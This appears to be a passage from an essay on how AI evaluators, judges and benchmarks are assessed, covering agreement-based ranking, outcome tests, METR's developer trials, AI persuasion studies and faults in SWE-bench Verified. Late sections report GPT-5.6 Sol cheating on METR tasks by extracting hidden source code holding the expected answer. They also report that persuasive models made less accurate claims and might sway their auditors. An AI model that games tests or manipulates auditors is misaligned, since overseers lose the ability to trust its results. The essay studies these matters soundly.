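Omar and colleagues use people as the reference for judging a model. One can go further and rank all the judges, human and model, by how much they agree with each other, without an answer key. This works surprisingly well under the right conditions.

Suppose judges pass or fail a large number of answers, each of which really is either safe or unsafe. Judge 1 is right with probability *p*₁ and judge 2 with probability *p*₂, whichever the correct verdict is. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing judge 1 is wrong about an answer tells us nothing about whether judge 2 is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

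*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Rearranging this gives:

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

If *p* is a judge's accuracy, 2*p* − 1 measures how much better the judge is than a coin flip, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of judge 1's score, 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. The score is therefore 0.8, and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives accuracies of 0.8 for judge 2 and 0.7 for judge 3, without anyone needing to know the correct verdict on any answer.

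We have to assume that the judges do better than chance. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce exactly the same rates of agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because judges who are usually wrong about the same yes-or-no question also tend to agree.

Independence is much harder to secure. Suppose judge 1's accuracy is still 0.9, but judges 2 and 3 are copies of each other, each with an accuracy of 0.8. They might be two model judges built from the same underlying model. They agree with each other on every answer and with judge 1 on 74% of answers. The same calculation gives 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1 for the square of judge 1's score, so the score is 0.48 and judge 1's accuracy appears to be 0.74, while the copies appear to be perfect.

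| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges: real accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Independent judges: estimate from agreement | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Judges 2 and 3 are copies: real accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judges 2 and 3 are copies: estimate from agreement | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best judge has come last, and nothing in the figures gives a warning, because the estimates fit all three agreements exactly.

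Adding a fourth judge would show that some judges share errors, but not which ones. Suppose judge 4 has an accuracy of 0.7 and errs independently of the rest. Judges 1 and 4 will then agree on 66% of answers. If judges 2 and 3, the copies, were perfect, judge 1's accuracy would be 0.74 and judge 4's would be 0.62, and as independent judges they would agree on only about 56%. So at least one pair must share errors, in this case judges 2 and 3. But the verdicts would be the same if judges 2 and 3 were perfect and judges 1 and 4 shared some of their mistakes. In general, we can treat any judge's verdicts as correct and count the other judges' departures from them as errors, provided we allow those errors to be related.

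We can therefore use agreement to rank judges only if we also know something else about them. A company may know that it built two judges from one model, or that its nurses trained at different hospitals. It can also look at outcomes, which don't depend on the judges' votes.

The idea of estimating accuracy without an answer key goes back to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Xu and Jurgens explain that it estimates the correct labels and the annotators' error rates together. A program can start from the majority labels, calculate how often each annotator departs from them, give the more accurate annotators more weight, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Unlike the equations above, the full model allows an annotator to make one kind of mistake more often than another.

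Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has a single hidden correct label and treats disagreement as error. It therefore cannot represent judges who apply different standards. If two judges rate the chatbot's answers for clarity and the third rates them for safety, the first two will look accurate, whatever the label is supposed to mean, and the third will look careless. Some later methods estimate a separate correct label for each demographic group. These methods allow for differences between groups, but members of the same group may still have copied their errors from a common source.

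The test for whether a model can replace human annotators can also slightly favor models that share the annotators' errors. Omar and colleagues simulated human annotators who tended to choose the same wrong label when they made a mistake. Models more accurate than these annotators always passed if they had the same tendency, but passed only 91% of the time if they did not.

### Doing without convergence

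Some AI researchers think that pragmatists should not share the expectation, held by people who rank judges by agreement, that good judges will converge on the same verdicts. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw on Rorty to argue that societies should decide which rights and responsibilities it is useful to give to which AI systems, instead of trying to discover what a person really is. They describe pragmatism as a view on which "nothing rests on the rational convergence of scientific conversation". For example, they write that classical and quantum mechanics use basic concepts that are hard to combine, but a pragmatist would call both useful and let physicists get on with their work.

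Leibo and colleagues' position is closer to James's pluralism than to his hope for a final opinion. They also go further than James or Dewey, because they say that a pragmatist asks whether a proposition is useful, not whether it is true.

Their approach would suit some of the disagreements in this section, though they are not writing about evaluators. A developer who followed it would not assume that nurses and laypeople must eventually agree about the answer on the sore leg. She could use the nurses' labels to decide whether the chatbot should mention clots, and the laypeople's to decide how to word the warning. She also would not be impressed by two model judges that agree about everything, because she would not treat agreement as a sign of truth. James and Peirce valued convergence because they thought a shared reality would produce it, but a shared source of error can also produce it.

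The approach is less helpful when the developer has to find out whether the labels are useful. The nurses' labels help prevent missed clots only if the answers they pass do not persuade people with clots to stay at home. The nurses might wrongly believe that their labels meet this condition. To check, the developer would need to know what later happened to the users, and she would expect any two careful readers of the same scans to usually agree about who had a clot. She can stop hoping that opinions about good answers will converge in general, but she still has to rely on agreement about particular facts, such as who had a clot.

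## Testing evaluators by what follows from their verdicts

A developer who wants to know whether her evaluators' labels are useful has to look at outcomes, meaning what people later observe when they use or check an output. Ranking judges by outcomes can produce a different order from ranking them by agreement.

### Two judges and a hundred repairs

Suppose a washing machine company has a chatbot that tells customers how to fix common faults, and it wants a model judge to screen the answers. It asks a panel of employees to approve or reject each of 100 answers. Then it has technicians follow all 100 sets of instructions on faulty machines, which few companies would pay for. Seventy repairs work and 30 fail.

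The panel approved all 70 answers that worked, but also 20 that failed. Judge A copied the panel every time. Judge B approved 63 answers that worked and 3 that failed, and the panel approved those 3 as well.

| | Approved, worked | Approved, failed | Rejected, would have worked | Rejected, would have failed | Agreement with panel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
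| Judge B | 63 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 76% | 90% |

A company that chose a judge by how often the judge agrees with people would choose A, although B is right more often. All of A's mistakes are false approvals, where it approves an answer that fails. B makes only 3 of those, but it also makes 7 false rejections, where it rejects an answer that would have worked.

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and customers may not. Let *c* be the cost of one false approval, measured in false rejections. A's mistakes then cost 20*c*, and B's cost 3*c* + 7. B is the better judge when

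20*c* > 3*c* + 7, so *c* > 7/17, or about 0.41.

If a customer follows bad advice about a blocked filter, he loses ten minutes before calling the technician he would have needed anyway. If the judge rejects good advice, the customer pays a technician £80 for a job he could have done himself. For him *c* is far below 0.41, and A is the better judge. If the advice is about wiring, a false approval could kill someone, and nearly everyone would prefer B.

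The numbers 20, 3 and 7 come from the technicians' work, but *c* cannot, because it depends on the purposes of whoever uses the judge. Setting *c* is the same choice James described between his two rules, to believe truth and to avoid error. People don't have to agree on an exact value, though. Someone who sets *c* at 1 and someone who sets it at 1,000 will both choose B.

A hundred answers is a small sample. The judges disagree on only 24 of them, with B right on 17 and A on 7. If the judges were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

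The result also depends on how good the chatbot is. Suppose engineers improve it until 95 of every 100 answers work, and each judge goes on approving the same share of good answers and the same share of bad ones. A will now make about 3 mistakes per 100 answers and B will make 10, so A becomes the more accurate judge. B is still better for anyone who sets *c* above about 3.4, but that is eight times the old threshold. The company's evidence for B comes from a bad chatbot, so it should test B again on the improved one.

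### Outcomes that nobody sees

Once the technicians go back to their usual work, the company learns only about the answers it releases. If B does the screening, customers try 66 answers and 63 of them work, a success rate of 95%. Nobody tries the 7 good answers that B rejected, so those mistakes never appear in B's record.

A third judge could do even better on this record by approving only 10 answers, all of which work. Its success rate would be 100%, even though it rejected 60 good answers. It would be a better choice than B only for someone who thinks a false approval is more than about 18 times as bad as a false rejection. If the company rewards judges for their visible record, it will push all of them towards this kind of caution.

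One remedy is to release a few rejected answers at random. B rejects 34 answers, of which 7 would work, so a random sample of 10 should reveal about two mistakes. The company could do this with advice about filters but hardly with advice about wiring. Another remedy is to let the panel decide what to release while B records its verdicts in private. Because the panel approves every good answer, this would reveal all 7 of B's false rejections. A stricter panel would have blocked some of those 7 answers, leaving B's mistakes about them undetected.

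In medicine, researchers can sometimes look for an outcome that does not depend on what the chatbot told the patient. If a clinic scans everyone who reports a swollen calf after a flight, it will find out who had a clot, regardless of whether the judge passed the chatbot's answer.

Other outcomes come too late to be useful for testing the judge. If a chatbot tells someone that a mole is harmless, several years may pass before anyone finds a cancer, and by then the developers will have replaced both the chatbot and the judge. They could sensibly ask a dermatologist to look at the mole now, but that replaces the outcome with a second evaluator's opinion, and they then need to know the dermatologist's record.

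A verdict can also change the outcome that is supposed to test it. Suppose a judge flags the chatbot's answer about the sore leg as unsafe, and the makers add a line telling users to see a doctor the same day. Users with clots get treatment and recover. Someone who counts injured users will find none and may conclude that the judge raises false alarms. A verdict can also make a judge look right, as when a website puts the stories its model judge rates highest on the front page. Those stories will attract the most readers whether or not the ratings are any good.

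Questions of taste may have no outcome to check a verdict against. A reader can test a judge's prediction that she will enjoy a story, but not its verdict that the story is good.

These difficulties help explain why researchers so often compare model judges with people's opinions. The evaluation of paediatric answers, for example, used physicians' ratings as the standard rather than what happened to any child. Omar and colleagues could check accuracy only on their set of small photographs, because it is much easier to establish what a photograph shows than whether advice was good.

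### Developers who thought they were faster

Companies often rely on users to report outcomes, but people can be wrong about a tool they use every day, even on a plain question of fact. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They studied 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average.

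The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

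The developers reported their own working times, so they, like Plato's gymnastics teacher, supplied the premise that counted against their own belief. To report a time, a developer had to keep track of what he had done that day, but to say how much time AI had saved him, he also had to imagine doing the same task without it. The researchers assigned tasks at random, which let them replace that guess with a comparison of reported times.

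The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly be between 2% and 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn that the trial does not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later tools would slow these developers down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

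The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. The rejected answers raised the same problem, but here the people under study decided which outcomes the researchers would never see. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. People can use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of days, but the display may not be worth much. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the first trial or overcorrected in response to it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

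Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

AI companies use reports of this kind to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that such questions are hard to answer accurately. The claims were larger by the autumn, when The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

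The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how far the employees were wrong. Someone may write code 12 times as fast and then wait a week for a computer to train the model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into answering and because an individual's gain differs from the company's.

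Outsiders can only partly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR's record on other questions is still a reason to trust its estimate.

Accurate measurements can lead to different verdicts on the same tool. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, the delay came in human review, which took longer as more of the code needed revision. A manager who counts code will therefore rate these tools higher than one who counts finished software.

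### Winning people over

Developers also measure success by whether users accept an answer or come to agree with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) showed how readily AI can produce agreement. In the first experiment, people rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again.

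The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

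The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers gave debaters extra coaching and limited one group of AI replies to human length and speed. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points without those limits but had no advantage with them. Much of its success therefore depended on how much and how quickly it could write, neither of which shows whether a policy is good.

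More information gives people better reasons to change their minds, as a defender of assent might say, provided it is accurate and not one-sided. But the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves little time to check. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites an earlier study by Hackenburg and others in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

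Suppose the makers of the health chatbot measure what share of users accept its advice to rest a sore leg at home. A new version gives the same advice more convincingly, and acceptance rises from 60% to 80%. The chatbot has improved on this measure. But if ten of the users who get this advice have clots, the number of them who stay at home rises from about six to about eight.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did. In their last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. Giving money is a harder test than changing a rating, and it is the outcome that matters to the charity. But a donor who wants to help children still does not know whether her gift has helped any, so from her standpoint the payment is only a kind of assent.

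The researchers warn that AI systems could also influence the people who audit them. Their experiments did not test auditors, but guarding against this influence takes little effort. If a model judge explains each verdict in writing, the company can have its panel vote before anyone reads the explanation, just as the vintner can hide her prediction until the customer has tasted the wine.

### Faults in the yardstick

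Software tests are evaluators whose verdicts seem not to depend on people's opinions at all, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare models. Each problem comes from a bug that people reported and fixed in a public software project. A model reads the bug report and the existing code and writes its own fix, which passes if it satisfies tests that the model has not seen.

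OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of those tests. Experts had already reviewed 1,699 problems to select the 500, with three people reading each one. For the audit, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

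In 49 cases the tests were too narrow and rejected repairs that worked. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In 26 cases the tests were too broad because they checked for something the description had not requested. In one of these, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three. The tests in the remaining 7 cases had other problems.

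The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 problems are about 16% of all 500. Selecting hard problems also determined which faults the engineers were likely to find. Tests that wrongly reject good repairs make models fail, so they turn up among the hard problems. Most tests that wrongly accept bad repairs would be among the 362 problems that nobody audited, because such tests make a problem look easy.

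OpenAI also found that models' training data included some of the problems and solutions. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted. A pass on one of the faulty problems may therefore show only that the model reproduced the original fix from its training data.

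The engineers found these faults by comparing each test with the problem description, without needing a perfect test. They relied on a principle that the benchmark's builders already accepted, that a programmer should be able to pass by doing what the description says. The engineers can be wrong too, and OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the review. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited it for faults too.

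Even sound tests need a scoring rule. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

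METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the lengths its tasks can measure reliably.

None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same skill as working it out. If METR leaves such attempts out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

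OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published about this work. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR may still be honest, but OpenAI's right of approval gives the public less reason to rely on the evaluation.

### What James, Dewey and a relativist would each do

Followers of James, followers of Dewey and cognitive relativists could all accept the counts in these cases, since they agree on what a working washing machine looks like, but they would disagree about how to use the counts.

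James's follower might let customers choose their own judge for jobs that put nobody else at risk. Someone who enjoys tinkering could see every answer that A approves, and someone more nervous could see only those that B approves.

Dewey's follower would look for ways to change how much harm the errors do. Suppose most of the damage from bad instructions happens because customers forget to turn off the water. The company can put a reminder at the top of every answer. Each false approval will then do less harm, which may change the choice between A and B.

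The relativist would publish the threshold of 0.41 and add that no value of *c* is correct apart from somebody's purposes. She would also ask whose purposes the company had overlooked, such as those of the technicians who lose work when a customer's repair succeeds.

The developer trial raises a problem for James's advice to follow people with more experience. These developers had years of experience, but it did not correct their sense of how long work took, because they had never had to do comparable tasks with and without AI and add up the hours. James's follower could reply that time is only one of the things developers know about. One developer told METR that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking taxis. Even though a clock measures the hours more accurately than developers can, they are better placed to judge how tiring the work was.

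A Deweyan would care more about how to design the next trial than about who was right. METR has considered shorter and more intensive experiments, with higher pay to keep people from dropping out. It also suspected that people were using AI for extra tasks that mattered less, so it decided to ask about value as well as speed. Dewey wanted this kind of change, in which investigators question whether they are measuring the right thing. The relativist does not dispute the measured times, since the developers accept clocks too. She would object only if METR claimed that productivity really is value, or speed.

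For GPT-5.6 Sol, the relativist would report all three estimates, each with its scoring rule. A Jamesian would ask what difference each estimate makes to somebody's plans. An employer who wants to leave the model alone with a day's work should count cheating as failure, because she wants the work done properly. Someone defending a computer system against the model should treat cheating as an ability, because a model that can find hidden answers may find other hidden things. A Deweyan would try to build tasks on which cheating is impossible, and would consider the question open until then.

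Jülich wants AI systems to be able to give that kind of answer. He argues that when the stakes are high, even a reliable system should not say yes or no unless it can show grounds that other people can check and challenge. Otherwise it should return the verdict "Undetermined". He takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it, but the requirement also resembles Dewey's warranted assertibility. Such a requirement would help a user of judge B, who knows that about one in 22 of its approvals is wrong but not which ones.

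Dewey would also require that judgements made on such grounds turn out well when people act on them, since a system could cite its sources faithfully and still give bad advice. James would point out that a person with a swollen leg has to do something tonight. If the system's only answer is that the matter is undetermined and she goes to bed, she has acted as though her leg were fine.

The relativist can also defend the tests that OpenAI's engineers rejected. The software's maintainers might say that they needed a function with exactly that name because they planned to use it elsewhere, and that a repair without it was incomplete for them. A Deweyan would agree that the test may have served their purpose well. It became a bad test when other people used it to measure models that had no access to the maintainers' plans.
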